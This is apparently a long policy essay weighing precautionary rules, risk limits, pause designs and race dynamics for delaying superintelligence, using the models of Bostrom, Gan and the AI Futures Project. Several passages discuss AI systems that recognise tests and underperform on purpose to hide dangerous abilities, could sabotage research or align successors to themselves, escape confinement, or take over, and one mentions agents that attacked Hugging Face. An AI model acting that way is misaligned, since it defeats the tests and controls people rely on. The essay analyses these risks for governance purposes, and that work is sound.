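The threat from AI is realistic enough, since the median AI researcher in the 2023 survey put the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment at 5 percent. Estimates also vary widely, which suggests that nobody has a reliable probability. These two conditions are in some tension, because anyone who dismisses a threat as unrealistic has already judged it improbable.

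Extinction is clearly unacceptable, but a precautionary rule also requires the guaranteed minimum to be acceptable. People will disagree about whether a world without superintelligence meets that condition, because a healthy 20-year-old could expect an ordinary life in it, while someone with terminal cancer would die within months.

Defenders of early AI mainly dispute the condition that people care little about the gains. The 1,400 years of life in Bostrom's model would be a large benefit. Sunstein agrees that eliminating the worst outcomes of AI would sacrifice extraordinary gains in health, money and safety. Gardiner thought that climate change met the condition because the world economy could manage the cost of cutting emissions. Sunstein finds this implausible even for climate change, since deep and immediate cuts would make energy much more expensive and push people into poverty.

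Aldred, whose view the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, instead takes the condition to mean that some outcomes are so bad that no gain, however large, could compensate for them. Few people see their own deaths this way, since they accept a small risk of dying when they drive to a restaurant, but they might see the end of humanity this way.

A temporary delay also gives up much less than a permanent ban. During a five-year delay, about 310 million people would die, and everyone else would receive the benefits five years late. From the impersonal view, that loss is a tiny part of the total gain, so the condition is nearly met. But those who died could lose everything they hoped to gain.

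### Maximin favours a ban

Maximin doesn't support a temporary delay. In the next table, which uses invented values, a superintelligence is either safe already, dangerous now but safe after ten years of research, or dangerous whenever anyone launches it.

| Option | Safe already | Safe after research | Never safe | Worst outcome | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch now | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 90 |
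| Wait ten years, then launch | 90 | 90 | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| Never launch | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 60 |

Launching in ten years could still end in catastrophe, so under maximin it is no better than launching today, and the best choice is never to launch. But if the research also reveals whether the system is safe, people could cancel a dangerous launch. Waiting would then be worth 90, 90 or 40, which is at least as good as a ban in every case. The argument for a delay would then depend on the value of being able to cancel the launch.

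The last column of the table is for a rival rule, minimax regret, which chooses the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. An option's regret is the difference between its value and that of the best option in the same situation. Here the rule favours waiting, even if people learn nothing about whether the system is safe. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Chisholm and Clarke prefer this rule for precaution because it gives some weight to lost benefits, while Hansson objects that precaution means avoiding the worst outcome.

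Both rules still require a judgement about how good a world without superintelligence would be. That world is worth 40 in the table, but if it were worth more than 50, minimax regret would also favour a ban.

### Every option is dangerous

Precautionary principles became influential through environmental law. Hardly anyone objects to the weak version in the 1992 Rio Declaration, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no excuse for postponing cost-effective action against serious or irreversible damage. A 1998 meeting of scientists, lawyers and environmentalists at Wingspread went further and put the burden of proof on whoever proposes a potentially harmful activity. For AI, this would require developers to prove that a system is safe before they launch it.

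Sunstein (2002), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, argues that strong versions of the principle give no guidance. Regulation, inaction, and everything in between create risks, so a rule against creating risks forbids every option. Genetically modified crops might damage the environment, for example, but banning them might deprive poor people of cheap food.

Launching advanced AI could kill everyone, and delaying it could let people die of diseases it would have cured. If a war or pandemic could end humanity while a ban was in force, the worst outcome of a ban is also extinction. Every option in the table would then have a worst outcome of 0, and maximin would rank them all equally.

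Sunstein thinks the precautionary principle seems useful only because people overlook some of the dangers. They dislike losses more than they like equal gains, and they worry more about unfamiliar risks than familiar ones. Old age is a familiar danger, which could explain why deaths from it during a delay receive so little attention. But people also tend to neglect disasters they have never seen, and nobody has seen a superintelligence fail, so they may neglect that risk too.

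Bostrom makes a similar objection to Yudkowsky and Soares, who claim that if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone dies. He replies that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies". Forgoing AI is therefore not a safe baseline for measuring the danger of building it.

Sunstein nevertheless defends some forms of precaution. In *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), he proposed that regulators who know little about an irreversible harm should pay to keep the option of preventing it later. He also favoured special precautions against worst cases when a catastrophe is possible. In his 2024 article, he suggests asking how much worse one option's worst outcome is than another's, and how much people would lose by avoiding that outcome. People can often answer both questions roughly without probabilities.

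He warns that a society that tried to eliminate every uncertain catastrophe could spend all its money on the first and have nothing left for harms it knows are likely. Still, he thinks strong protective measures are reasonable when a real catastrophe is possible and waiting for more information before acting would be imprudent, even if the measures later turn out to have been excessive.

### Is extinction worse than everyone dying?

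"Everyone dies" means different things in the two slogans. Without superintelligence, people die one after another and their descendants carry on, whereas if a launch causes extinction, everyone dies at about the same time and nobody comes after them. Bostrom's reply is therefore strongest if extinction is no worse than the deaths it involves.

If a virus made everyone permanently infertile but shortened nobody's life, humanity would end in about a century without a single early death. Most people would still consider this a terrible disaster, which suggests that they care about more than the number of deaths. Part of the horror comes from suffering, such as the grief of people who wanted children and the misery of the last old people with nobody to look after them. But the outcome would probably still be terrible even if robots provided excellent care.

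The person-affecting view can explain some of this. A scientist may spend her life studying a disease she doesn't expect to see cured, and her work would lose much of its point if there were no later patients. Extinction would frustrate hopes like hers for billions of living people at once.

On the other side, a species has no experiences and can't suffer. A woman who dies of cancer loses as much as she would if everybody else died with her. Giving the species interests of its own could also justify sacrificing many actual people for an abstraction. These are serious objections to treating humanity's survival as the only goal, but they don't show that survival is worth nothing.

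Giving extinction even moderate extra weight would greatly lower the break-even risk. That risk is about 7 percent if extinction is exactly as bad as the deaths of everyone alive. It falls to about 3.6 percent if extinction is twice as bad, and to about 0.75 percent if it is ten times as bad.

### Giving worse outcomes more weight

The philosopher Lara Buchak offers a form of caution that considers more than the worst case. In *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change* (2019), she argues that reasonable people can agree about how good and how likely each outcome is and still choose differently, because they give different weight to the worse outcomes. Suppose success as a musician is worth 10 and has a 10 percent chance, success as a lawyer is worth 1 and has a 99 percent chance, and failure at either is worth 0. Music has a slightly higher expected value, 1 against 0.99, but it is still reasonable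 to go to law school.

Her alternative is risk-weighted expected utility. Rank the outcomes from worst to best, with values u₁ to uₙ, and let Pᵢ be the chance of getting outcome i or something better. The value of a gamble is then

u₁ + r(P₂)(u₂ − u₁) + … + r(Pₙ)(uₙ − uₙ₋₁).

The function r describes the person's attitude to risk. If r(P) = P, the calculation is ordinary expected utility. If r(P) = P², a 10 percent chance of improvement counts as only 1 percent, so music is worth 0.1 and law is worth about 0.98.

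In the running example, success is worth 100 and failure 0, so a launch is worth 100 × r(chance of success). In the next table, as before, each year of waiting subtracts 1 unit, and never launching is worth 40.

| Weighting r(P) | Value of launching at 20% risk | Best wait from 20% | Risk at launch | Highest risk at which launching now beats never launching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P (expected value) | 80 | 7 years | 9.6% | 60% |
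| P² | 64 | 13 years | 5.1% | 37% |
| P^2.5 | 57 | 15 years | 4.1% | 31% |

Buchak guesses that it is barely reasonable to care five times as much about the worse half of the outcomes as about the better half. The last row comes close to that limit. Maximin goes far beyond it because it gives the better outcomes no weight.

Attitudes to risk matter most when the stakes are high and people can gamble only once. Almost everyone would prefer a thousand coin flips that each pay $10 for heads to a thousand sure payments of $4, since the flips are nearly certain to pay more in total. Many would take the $4 if there were only one flip, and launching a superintelligence is closer to that case.

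But this kind of caution has a limited effect when the possible gain is very large. In Bostrom's choice between 40 more years of life and a gamble on 1,400, the maximum acceptable risk falls from 97 percent to 83 percent with P² and to 76 percent with P^2.5.

Risk weighting also requires probabilities, so it doesn't solve Knight's problem. Buchak leaves open what to do when those probabilities are imprecise. She notes that if every credible model gives a bad outcome at least some small probability, precaution may be recommended under all of them. A later paper, *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023), argues that caution about risk supports the precautionary principle better than a dislike of unknown odds does.

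### Risks that nobody agreed to

When you choose for other people, your own attitude to risk may not be the right one to use. Buchak proposes assuming that they are as cautious as a reasonable person can be, unless you know otherwise. For example, if the seatbelts in your car are broken, you need your passengers' permission to drive them, but not to arrive late because you repaired the belts first, even if they would rather have taken the risk.

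Buchak's principle would extend the wait in the running example from seven years to about fifteen. But she developed it for climate policy, where present people pay for precautions and future people would suffer most of the damage. If AI is delayed, the old and the sick could die waiting, and some of them might gladly accept the gamble of going ahead sooner. Buchak says her argument doesn't settle cases in which a policy could be wonderful for some people and terrible for others.

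A simpler argument, which doesn't depend on anyone's attitude to risk, is that a few developers have no right to gamble with everybody's lives without consent, even if the odds are good. Imposing a risk can't always require consent, or nobody could drive. But drivers impose small risks on one another under common rules, and the injured can claim compensation. AI developers could impose a large risk on billions of people who have no say in it, and if a failure killed everyone, nobody would be left to compensate.

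One reply is that delay also imposes deaths without consent, since nobody has asked the people who would die in the meantime whether they would prefer an early launch. If a lack of consent is enough to forbid the launch, it seems enough to forbid a ban too.

The argument is more convincing as a claim about who should decide. People often have to accept public decisions they voted against, including decisions about war and medicine, if the procedure was fair. They have no similar reason to accept the decision of a company's board. That supports taking the choice away from developers, but it doesn't determine the launch date. It also raises a problem for governments, since the US Congress can't consent on behalf of people in India.

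In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue that precaution is a general principle of international law and that, together with the human right to life, it obliges states to regulate AI to reduce the risk of extinction. Lawyers still dispute what the principle requires. A duty to regulate is also not necessarily a duty to delay, and a patient waiting for a cure could appeal to the same right to life against delay.

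### Fixed limits on risk

Regulators of other dangerous industries set a limit on risk in advance rather than recalculating costs and benefits for every machine. In aviation, a failure that would destroy an aircraft should happen no more than about once in a billion flight-hours. US guidance for nuclear power limits the frequency of damage to a reactor's core to below 1 in 10,000 a year.

The aviation limit came from accident records. Serious accidents had happened about once every million flight-hours, and faults in the aircraft's systems had caused about a tenth of them. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, so they allowed at most one such accident in ten million flight-hours. They assumed that an aircraft has about a hundred possible catastrophic faults and divided the total equally among them, which limits each fault to one occurrence in a billion flight-hours.

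In 1986, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission decided that a nuclear plant should not raise its neighbours' risk of accidental death, or their risk of death from cancer, by more than 0.1% of the existing level. The core-damage limit is a simpler stand-in for the cancer goal.

A similar limit for AI would be extremely strict. A tenth of a percent of the world's yearly deaths is about 62,000, the expected number of deaths from a 1 in 130,000 chance of killing everyone. In the running example, research would take about 97 years to lower the risk from 20 percent to that level, and almost everyone alive today would be dead by then. Meeting the 1 in 10,000 limit for core damage, which is far less harmful than extinction, would still take 72 years. One proposed limit for AI companies is much looser and would allow a risk of 1 percent a month.

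The aviation limit was also achievable because it was based on what existing aircraft could do. Engineers can't watch one aircraft for a billion hours, but they can test its parts and combine their failure rates. Developers can't do this for a superintelligence, whose most dangerous fault might be a goal that nobody has noticed. A company's claim to have met a limit of 1 in 130,000 would therefore deserve little trust.

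Experts seem torn about borrowing such limits. For *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025), researchers from Oxford, the OECD and the Centre for the Governance of AI surveyed 166 experts in autumn 2024. Respondents rated statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

| Statement | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Limits on risk should inform decisions to deploy | 1.22 |
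| Limits from other dangerous industries can help to justify those for AI | 0.61 |
| Limits from other industries may not apply to AI | 0.82 |
| A lack of reliable ways to estimate risk makes limits hard to use | 1.23 |
| Companies may play down risks to stay within the limits | 1.44 |
| Companies alone should set the limits | −1.43 |
| A company must not deploy a system that exceeds a limit | 0.00 |

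Survey respondents wanted risk estimates to influence decisions, but on average they were neutral about making a numerical limit binding. They preferred to examine a system more closely if it exceeded the limit. The survey's weaknesses are that fewer than half of the invited experts took part and that they were never asked directly whether limits are a suitable tool for AI.

They were much firmer about red lines, which Schuett and colleagues define as abilities that no AI should have, whatever the safeguards. They gave an average rating of 1.27 to the statement that companies should pause development and deployment after crossing one. A group of Western and Chinese scientists lists examples that include an AI copying or improving itself without human approval, and an AI carrying out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July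 2026 came close to the second.

A red line lets regulators act without estimating the probability of a catastrophe. They still have to decide in advance which abilities are too dangerous and find out whether a system has them. A model that recognises a test could hide an ability by performing badly on purpose, so developers might cross the line without knowing it.

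## How much safety does a month of delay buy, and when does it buy most?

Delay reduces the danger only if people use the time well. Amodei writes that the question for earlier pause proposals was always what people would do with the extra time. He thinks there was no good answer in 2023, because the models of that time couldn't act coherently as agents and weren't capable of significant deception or cyberattacks. Working on their alignment risks felt to him like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

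He finds current models far more informative, and now wants companies to spend an extra year or two aligning and safeguarding their systems while outside evaluators check the work. But he thinks little time is left. AI has advanced much faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because it increasingly helps build its successors. He worries that within six to twelve months, a more capable version of the group of agents that attacked Hugging Face could take over the entire internet.

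The comparison with bacteria understates the value of the early research, since researchers had already learned from those weak models how to train assistants on human feedback. Time before the critical systems exist may also be valuable because the work is slow. Carlsmith argues in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* that developers need enough time at each stage to make sure the next stage won't destroy humanity. Even if AI systems end up doing most of the alignment research, he says, the amount of time they have still matters.

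According to a post on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, researchers could easily need many years before they can be confident that methods that seem to have worked actually did. Lifland also doubts that a year or two would be enough. If this is right, much of the work has to happen before the critical systems exist, or companies will have to hold back a finished system for years.

### Before and after the capable system exists

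Bostrom's formula for the basic launch date assumes that research always lowers the risk at the same rate. In a more detailed model, he lets the rate depend on whether the dangerous system exists yet. In the first phase, before it exists, researchers have to work on weaker systems and on theory without knowing which algorithms will matter, and he expects moderate progress. In the second phase, they can examine the real system, run it in confinement and use its abilities to speed up their own work. He expects a burst of progress that slows as the easier problems run out.

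The next table shows one of his schedules for the second phase, starting from a 20 percent risk when the system first exists.

| Stage | Length | Yearly fall in risk | Risk at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| First work on the real system | 3.6 months | 70% | 13.9% |
| Continued fast progress | 1 year | 25% | 10.5% |
| Slower progress | 5 years | 5% | 8.1% |
| Fundamental research | No limit | 2% | Keeps falling slowly |

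The first 3.6 months of a pause lower the risk by about 6 percentage points, while the five years of slower progress lower it by less than 2.5. Under Bostrom's usual assumptions about death rates, impatience and caution, there should be no pause if the risk starts at 1 percent. The best pause is 3.6 months at 5 percent, 1.3 years at 20 or 50 percent, and 6.3 years at 80 percent. Each of these pauses ends when a stage ends and progress suddenly slows, so their lengths mostly reflect where Bostrom drew the boundaries between stages.

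In the model, it can also be better to reach the second phase sooner and then pause before launch, which Bostrom sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Suppose capable systems would normally arrive in ten years, and research until then removes 5 percent of the remaining risk each year, so that a risk of 20 percent today falls to 12 percent by the time they arrive. After a pause of 3.6 months, the launch would come 10.3 years from now at a risk of about 8.3 percent. But if people could build the system today, the best course in the model would be to build it, pause for 1.3 years and launch at a risk of 10.5 percent. They would accept about two more percentage points of risk to get the benefits nine years sooner.

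Someone who cares only about humanity's long-term survival shouldn't hurry in this way. If other dangers carry a risk of 0.1 percent a year, then under Binder's rule she should wait until the launch risk falls to about 4.7 percent. If she builds the system today, reaching that level takes 33 years, because most of that time is spent in the slowest stage of research. If she lets the first ten years run as normal, it takes less than 18. The advice to move fast therefore depends both on the burst and on counting only people alive now.

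The burst of progress is plausible, but only if researchers can confine the system while they study it. If it can escape from the laboratory, the first critical try happens during the most productive months of research. Bostrom adds that the world may become more dangerous once such systems are close, for instance because weaker AI helps people make biological weapons. If the death rate doubled during the second phase, the best pause for a system with a 20 percent initial risk would shrink from 1.3 years to less than seven months.

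### Letting test results set the date

Research can make a system safer and also show how dangerous it is. Bostrom separates the two effects by supposing that nobody knows the risk when the system first exists. The risk is equally likely to be 1, 5, 20, 50, 80, 95 or 99 percent. Researchers test the system each time their work has removed another fifth of the remaining risk. Its chance of failing a test equals its risk at that point, so a system with an 80 percent risk has an 80 percent chance of failing.

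The average risk is 50 percent at the start. If researchers ran a single test then, a pass would lower their estimate to about 20 percent and a failure would raise it to about 80. The best plan therefore lets the launch date depend on test results. People launch early if the system keeps passing and continue working on it if it keeps failing. The tests can't reliably distinguish a 10 percent risk from a 20 percent one. They also become less frequent, going from about two months apart at first to more than four years apart once progress slows to 5 percent a year.

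Testing can shorten or lengthen the wait before launch. In one of Bostrom's scenarios, the best fixed pause is 6.3 years. With tests, the average wait falls to 4.2 years, though the average risk at launch rises from 15.4 to 16.9 percent. In another, tests double the average wait from 1.5 to 3 years and lower the risk from 15.1 to 11.5 percent. People do better on average in both cases, as long as those in charge are willing to postpone the launch after a bad result.

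All this assumes that dangerous systems fail tests more often than safe ones. The evidence on test awareness suggests they might instead recognise the test and behave well. If every system were a tenth as likely to fail as in Bostrom's model, a pass would lower the estimate from 50 percent to just 48, although a failure would still raise it to 80.

The problem could be worse if the most dangerous systems are also the best at recognising tests. Suppose systems with a risk of 80 percent or more always pass, and the rest behave as in the model. A pass would then raise the estimated risk slightly, to 51 percent, and a failure would lower it to below 40 percent. Launching after a run of passes would favour the systems that hide their danger best, and a fixed pause might well be safer. Developers need some evidence that doesn't depend on the system's behaviour in tests, for example from its internal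 activity, before they use test results to decide when to launch.

### Four ways to slow down

The safety gained from a month of delay can also depend on how a government imposes it. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026, proposes four options. The simplest is a temporary pause on improving the most capable models, including those that companies use only internally. A government could enforce it by requiring companies to use all their computing power to run existing models for outside customers. The project sees the pause as a stopgap, partly because companies could stockpile training data and their staff would keep finding ways to run models more cheaply.

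Under the second option, compute floors, companies would have to devote minimum shares of their computing power to certain uses. If the minimums were 70 percent for outside customers and 25 percent for safety research, at most 5 percent would be left for making models more capable. Regulators would struggle to tell safety research from capability research, so the project would make companies publish the code and results from the safety share. A company that used this share to improve its models would then pay the whole cost and give the results to its competitors. But companies might keep their best methods out of published work, which would make the safety research less relevant.

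The third option is to bar companies from using a model for AI research until, say, nine months after it finishes training. This lag weakens the feedback by which better AI speeds up AI research, so it has the most effect when progress is fastest. It also postpones the point at which a misaligned model could sabotage the research or align its successor to itself. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists a speed limit, similarly meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, among the principles in Amodei's latest proposal.

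The fourth option limits the risk itself. Outside assessors with the same access as employees would estimate the danger from each company, and the government would require each company to keep its risk below a threshold, such as 1 percent existential risk a month. The AI Futures Project thinks this would be the best option if done well, because a company could go faster by making its systems safer. It is also the easiest option to get wrong or abuse, because it depends entirely on the assessors' judgement. METR's reviews of company risk don't yet include such estimates.

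The project gives an example, with made-up estimates, of the period from the Automated Coder, an AI that fully automates software engineering, to an AI that dominates top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months and carries a 75 percent chance of an irreversible AI takeover. A risk cap lowers the chance to about 40 percent.

A monthly cap on risk limits the total only if the dangerous period is short. Three companies that each ran a 1 percent risk a month would reach a combined risk of 40 percent in about 17 months. If the slowdown stretched the period to 30 months and each company still ran the full 1 percent every month, the total would be about 60 percent.

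### Can a government limit both danger and delay?

A government that slows its own companies may also want to limit the delay, so that a foreign rival doesn't overtake them. Gan asks whether it can promise both. His scenario takes the 18 months and the 75 percent from the AI Futures Project and allows every advance in capability to come up to 12 months late. The company divides its growing computing power among customers, capability research and safety research. The hazard rate at any moment is

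[h(F) + k(F) × speed] × e^(−S).

Here F is the capability of the company's best model, and h is the state hazard from having that model in the world. The step hazard is k for each unit of capability gained, so the step hazard per month rises with the speed of progress. S is the stock of safety knowledge, and adding about 0.69 to it halves both hazards.

Without any safety knowledge, the final model would carry a state hazard of 2.82 a month, enough to cause a catastrophe after about eleven days on average. Gan's limit for the three companies together is 0.0492 a month, so safety knowledge has to cut the hazard 57-fold, or by about 5.8 halvings. If the company puts all its computing power into safety research, each halving takes about 2.9 months at the productivity Gan fits to the AI Futures Project's estimates, and the full reduction takes 17.2 months (calculated from unrounded figures).

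The 18 months of development plus the 12 months of permitted delay give 30 months for research, so 17.2 months of research would fit. But if research is less than 0.57 times as productive as the fitted value, it takes more than 30 months, and no rule can meet both the danger limit and the delay limit. A tighter danger limit makes this harder, since each halving adds 2.9 months of research.

A productivity of 0.57 still isn't enough in practice, because the company also needs computing power to develop the final model. Gan proposes that the company put everything into safety research for 12 months, then follow its original development path a year late. By then its computing power will have quadrupled, so the path will take an eighth of it instead of half, and the rest can go to safety.

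This plan fulfills both promises if productivity is at least 0.69 times the fitted value. At that level, it leaves an 8 percent risk of catastrophe, compared with 75 percent at full speed with the fitted productivity. Customers get nothing from the company for 30 months and lose 13 percent of the value of its services over five years. If the government can rule out any productivity below the fitted value, a version with 7.5 months of initial learning also fulfills both promises. Customers then lose 4.1 percent of the value of services over five years, and the risk of catastrophe is also about 8 percent.

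The plan depends heavily on early lessons remaining useful. If half of the safety knowledge becomes obsolete as capability rises, even the fitted productivity is too low for the plan to work. For values between 0.57 and 0.69, nobody has shown whether another plan could work.

### Nobody has measured safety productivity

The inputs to these calculations are judgements, as Gan says. He gets the fitted productivity by treating the risk cap in the AI Futures Project's example as a 12-month pause and calculating how productive research would have to be to lower the risk from 75 to 40 percent. Each month of research at the usual effort would have to remove 8.3 percent of all later hazard. Because this figure is the project's guess converted into a monthly rate, it provides no evidence about research.

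A different guess could easily reverse the conclusion. If the cap lowered the risk only to 60 percent, productivity would be 3.6 percent a month, according to a rough calculation with Gan's equations. It would then take more than 31 months to get below the same limit, so the government couldn't keep both promises.

The models in this debate assume very different rates. Some of the figures below refer to the risk of a single launch and others to a hazard over time, so they aren't strictly comparable, but that doesn't explain such large differences.

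| Assumption | Danger removed by a month of research |
|---|---|
| Bostrom, before capable systems exist (5% a year) | 0.4% |
| Running example (10% a year) | 0.9% |
| Bostrom, second stage with the real system | 2.4% |
| Gan, with 5% of computing power on safety | 8.3% |
| Bostrom, first months with the real system | 9.5% |
| Gan, with all computing power on safety | 21% |

If the rate in the running example were right for Gan's scenario, getting below his limit would take about 14 years, even with all computing power devoted to safety. The last row also shows that returns to computing power diminish quickly in his model. Twenty times as much makes learning only 2.7 times as fast, so a longer delay can achieve things that more computing power can't.

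The productivity of safety research seems very hard to measure directly, since the catastrophe it is meant to prevent hasn't happened. Researchers can count how often a model misbehaves before and after they apply a new method. But a method that halves ordinary misbehaviour might do nothing about the rare kind that causes a catastrophe, or it might teach the model to hide its misbehaviour. Amodei may well be right that current models have made safety research far more productive, but as Gan points out, that belief doesn't give a regulator a number to use.

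A government could instead choose a rule that works tolerably well under many assumptions. Gan compares several rules under ten versions of how safety research might work, with each rule adjusted to delay AI by about a year. Proceeding at full speed carries a 75 percent risk in every version.

| Rule | Change in the risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Compute floors | 15 to 71 points lower |
| Pause, with research computing power moved to safety | 21 to 68 points lower |
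| Lag on models used for research | From 36 points lower to 12 points higher |
| Risk cap | From 74 points lower to 24 points higher |

The first two rules move computing power into safety research early. Most of the delay from the other two comes late, when the current model is already dangerous and each extra month with it adds a lot of state risk. If safety research achieves nothing, the lag raises the risk by almost 17 points, and even the compute floors raise it by about 5. This is a serious problem for the risk cap, which the AI Futures Project considers the best option in principle.

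### Early or late

Gan gives a simple condition for whether another month is worthwhile. Let A be the total hazard that still lies ahead, m the rate at which research reduces it each month, and w the monthly hazard of the current model. A short pause, after which development continues as before, saves hazard at the rate

m × A − w.

At the start of Gan's scenario, A is 1.386, m is 0.086 and w is 0.002, so a month of delay saves about 0.117. This lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 72 percent. If the computing power normally used for capability research also goes to safety during that month, the probability falls to about 68 percent. When only the lives of existing people count, a month's delay has to lower the risk by about a sixteenth of a percentage point to save more lives than it loses. The first month of delay lowers it by nearly fifty times that much, even with the usual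 level of safety research.

A month of delay becomes less valuable as development goes on, because less danger remains for new knowledge to prevent and the current model becomes more dangerous to keep. With the usual safety effort, another month of delay does more harm than good from about month 16. When development runs at full speed, three quarters of the danger comes in the last three months, so a government that waits until the danger is obvious could easily wait too long.

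This seems to contradict Bostrom, who wants the pause to come late, and the AI Futures Project, which also values late time more because smarter AIs can help with the research. But Gan finds that even if research becomes three times as productive by the end, an immediate pause is still best, because early lessons protect every later model. If half of the early lessons also become obsolete, the best 12-month pause starts after about nine months. It lowers the risk to 27 percent, compared with 30 percent for an immediate pause. Starting too early therefore adds little risk in this case, but starting much too late can be worse than not pausing.

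A limit on the monthly hazard can require the pause to start even later. With the same assumptions and a limit of 0.15 a month, only a 12-month pause that starts between months 13.5 and 15.8 meets both requirements. An earlier pause produces too little knowledge that will protect the final models, and a later one starts after the hazard has already exceeded the limit.

The apparent disagreement about timing is also partly about words. Gan measures time from the Automated Coder, so even his earliest pause comes after AI can do all software engineering. Members of the AI Futures Project gave median dates between 2027 and 2030 for that milestone. They are confident that strong pacing should begin around then, but they disagree about whether it should begin now. Some think starting now would clearly be good, while others think it would be neutral or weakly good.

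Starting sooner would give officials practice, set a precedent, and avoid the risk that a government waiting for the milestone notices too late that AI has passed it. But an early slowdown might use up time that would be more valuable later. Bostrom also warns that if a pause comes too early and seems pointless, people may refuse to pause again when it would help.

### What happens when the pause ends

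A pause on training doesn't stop factories from making chips or researchers from finding better algorithms. When the pause ends, companies could use several years of accumulated improvements at once, and capability might jump. Bostrom lists this problem, known as overhang, among the ways a pause could backfire, because the jump could be more dangerous than steady progress and people would have had no chance to adapt to weaker systems first. The AI Futures Project worries about it mainly for international agreements, which could last for years and leave far more computing power unused.

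In Gan's scenario, computing power doubles every six months, so companies have four times as much after a year's pause. If they then put the usual half of it into capability research, they advance about twice as fast as they would have at the same level of capability without the pause. Under his plan of learning first, they instead keep development at its original speed and use the extra computing power for safety.

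Gan also finds that catching up quickly after a pause can reduce the risk. Suppose safety research achieves nothing and a company pauses for 12 months at the start. Waiting adds little danger because the current model is weak, and the company then catches up quickly, so it spends less time at each dangerous level. The probability of catastrophe falls by 4.7 percentage points. If the pause starts after about month 13, it raises the risk instead.

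This result assumes that a given gain in capability is equally dangerous at any speed. Under the overhang objection, a faster gain is more dangerous, and Gan accepts that catching up could add risk if danger rises more than in proportion to speed. It probably does at some point, since people need time to notice a failure and correct it.

The objection is therefore strongest against a pause that ends with no limits afterward. A government could avoid most of the problem by limiting capability research to an eighth of each company's computing power once development resumes. It would have to enforce that limit for another 18 months, while the companies had four times their old computing power and strong commercial reasons to use it.

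## Is delay still warranted if rivals go on or the pause is badly run?

The timing models describe a single decision-maker who can hold back every advanced AI system in the world and release one on the best day. Nobody has that power, because a company can delay only its own systems and a government can delay only those within its reach. If a less careful developer launches in the meantime, people will have died during the wait without the launch being any safer.

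In the running example, the best plan is to wait seven years, which is worth 83.4 units, compared with 80 for launching at once. Suppose a rival might launch immediately at a 30 percent risk, an outcome worth 70 units. Waiting seven years is then better only if the chance of the rival launching is below about 26 percent. Waiting one year gains only 1 unit, so the chance must be below about 9 percent.

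### Is it a prisoner's dilemma?

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if neither defects than if both do. If AI development is like this, restraint can't last without outside enforcement. Carlsmith thinks the comparison may make the problem look harder than it is.

He imagines two countries, yours and a rival, racing to build superintelligence. If you build it first, the chance of extinction is 50 percent. If your rival does, it is 60 percent. If neither of you rushes, it is 10 percent. Suppose you value a world led by your side at 100, one led by your rival at 50, a shared world at 75, and extinction at 0. If both rush, each has an even chance of being first. The table gives your expected value for each option.

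| | Rival rushes | Rival holds back |
|---|---|---|
| You rush | 35 | 50 |
| You hold back | 20 | 67.5 |

If one side rushes, the other should rush too, since coming first means a lower risk and a better world if people survive. But if one side holds back, the other would raise the risk of extinction from 10 to 50 percent by rushing, and winning isn't worth that. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag together but will each settle for a hare if they doubt their partner.

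With these values, you should hold back if you think there is at least a 46 percent chance that your rival will too. Carlsmith points out that expectations can therefore be self-fulfilling. A country that expects its rival to race has a reason to race, which gives the rival the same reason.

The result depends on how much each side fears the other's victory. Suppose you think a world led by your rival would be as bad as extinction, and a shared world would be half as good as a world you lead. Holding back together is then worth 45, less than the 50 from rushing alone, and the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. The result also depends on how much the slower pace lowers the risk. With the original values, if the risk stays above about 33 percent, you would do better to rush even against a rival who holds back.

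Cooperation can also be easier than in a stag hunt. If both sides launch a superintelligence and the two could fail independently, the chance that at least one causes extinction is 1 − 0.5 × 0.4, or 80 percent. Joining the race is then worth 15 and leaving it to your rival is worth 20, so holding back is better whatever your rival does.

All this requires both sides to believe in the danger. A government that thinks the risk is 1 percent no matter how fast anyone goes will rush whatever its rival does, and wouldn't want an agreement. For such a government, evidence about the danger matters more than a better treaty.

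### A race in which each side can watch the other

At Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. He said "I think so". Amodei agreed but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) start from this exchange and ask why such an agreement would be so hard to get.

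They model two firms that steadily advance their technology until they stop for good. A firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. While either firm continues, a disaster could end both firms' profits forever. The hazard depends only on how advanced the leading firm's technology is, and disappears once both firms stop.

A firm whose rival has stopped weighs the percentage gain in profit from another month of progress against that month's hazard. Suppose that each month of progress raises a firm's own profit by 3 percent and lowers its rival's by 2 percent, and that the monthly hazard starts at zero and rises by 0.1 percentage points a month. Under a binding agreement, both firms would stop after 10 months, when the hazard reaches the 1 percent a month that each gains on net when both progress, and the total risk would be about 5 percent. Without an agreement,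 each firm would continue until the hazard reaches the 3 percent it gains from its own progress, which takes 30 months and brings the total risk to 36 percent.

They do stop, however, if each sees at once what the other does. After month 30, a firm gains nothing by stopping alone, because the danger continues as long as its rival does. But a firm that stops knows that its rival will see this and then prefer to stop too. Fudenberg and Koh prove that, if both firms are rational and know this about each other, the race never goes beyond the point at which a firm would stop if its rival stood still.

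This result can fail if a firm takes too long to detect that its rival has stopped, because there are then outcomes in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain. If detection is fairly fast, both eventually stop, but they go on too long because each wants the other to stop first.

Distrust can break it too. Fudenberg and Koh study a simpler case, where both firms would already prefer to stop together, but each thinks its rival may be a fanatic who will never stop. With little trust, they always race until disaster. With moderate trust, they may either stop at once or race to the end. With high trust, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever.

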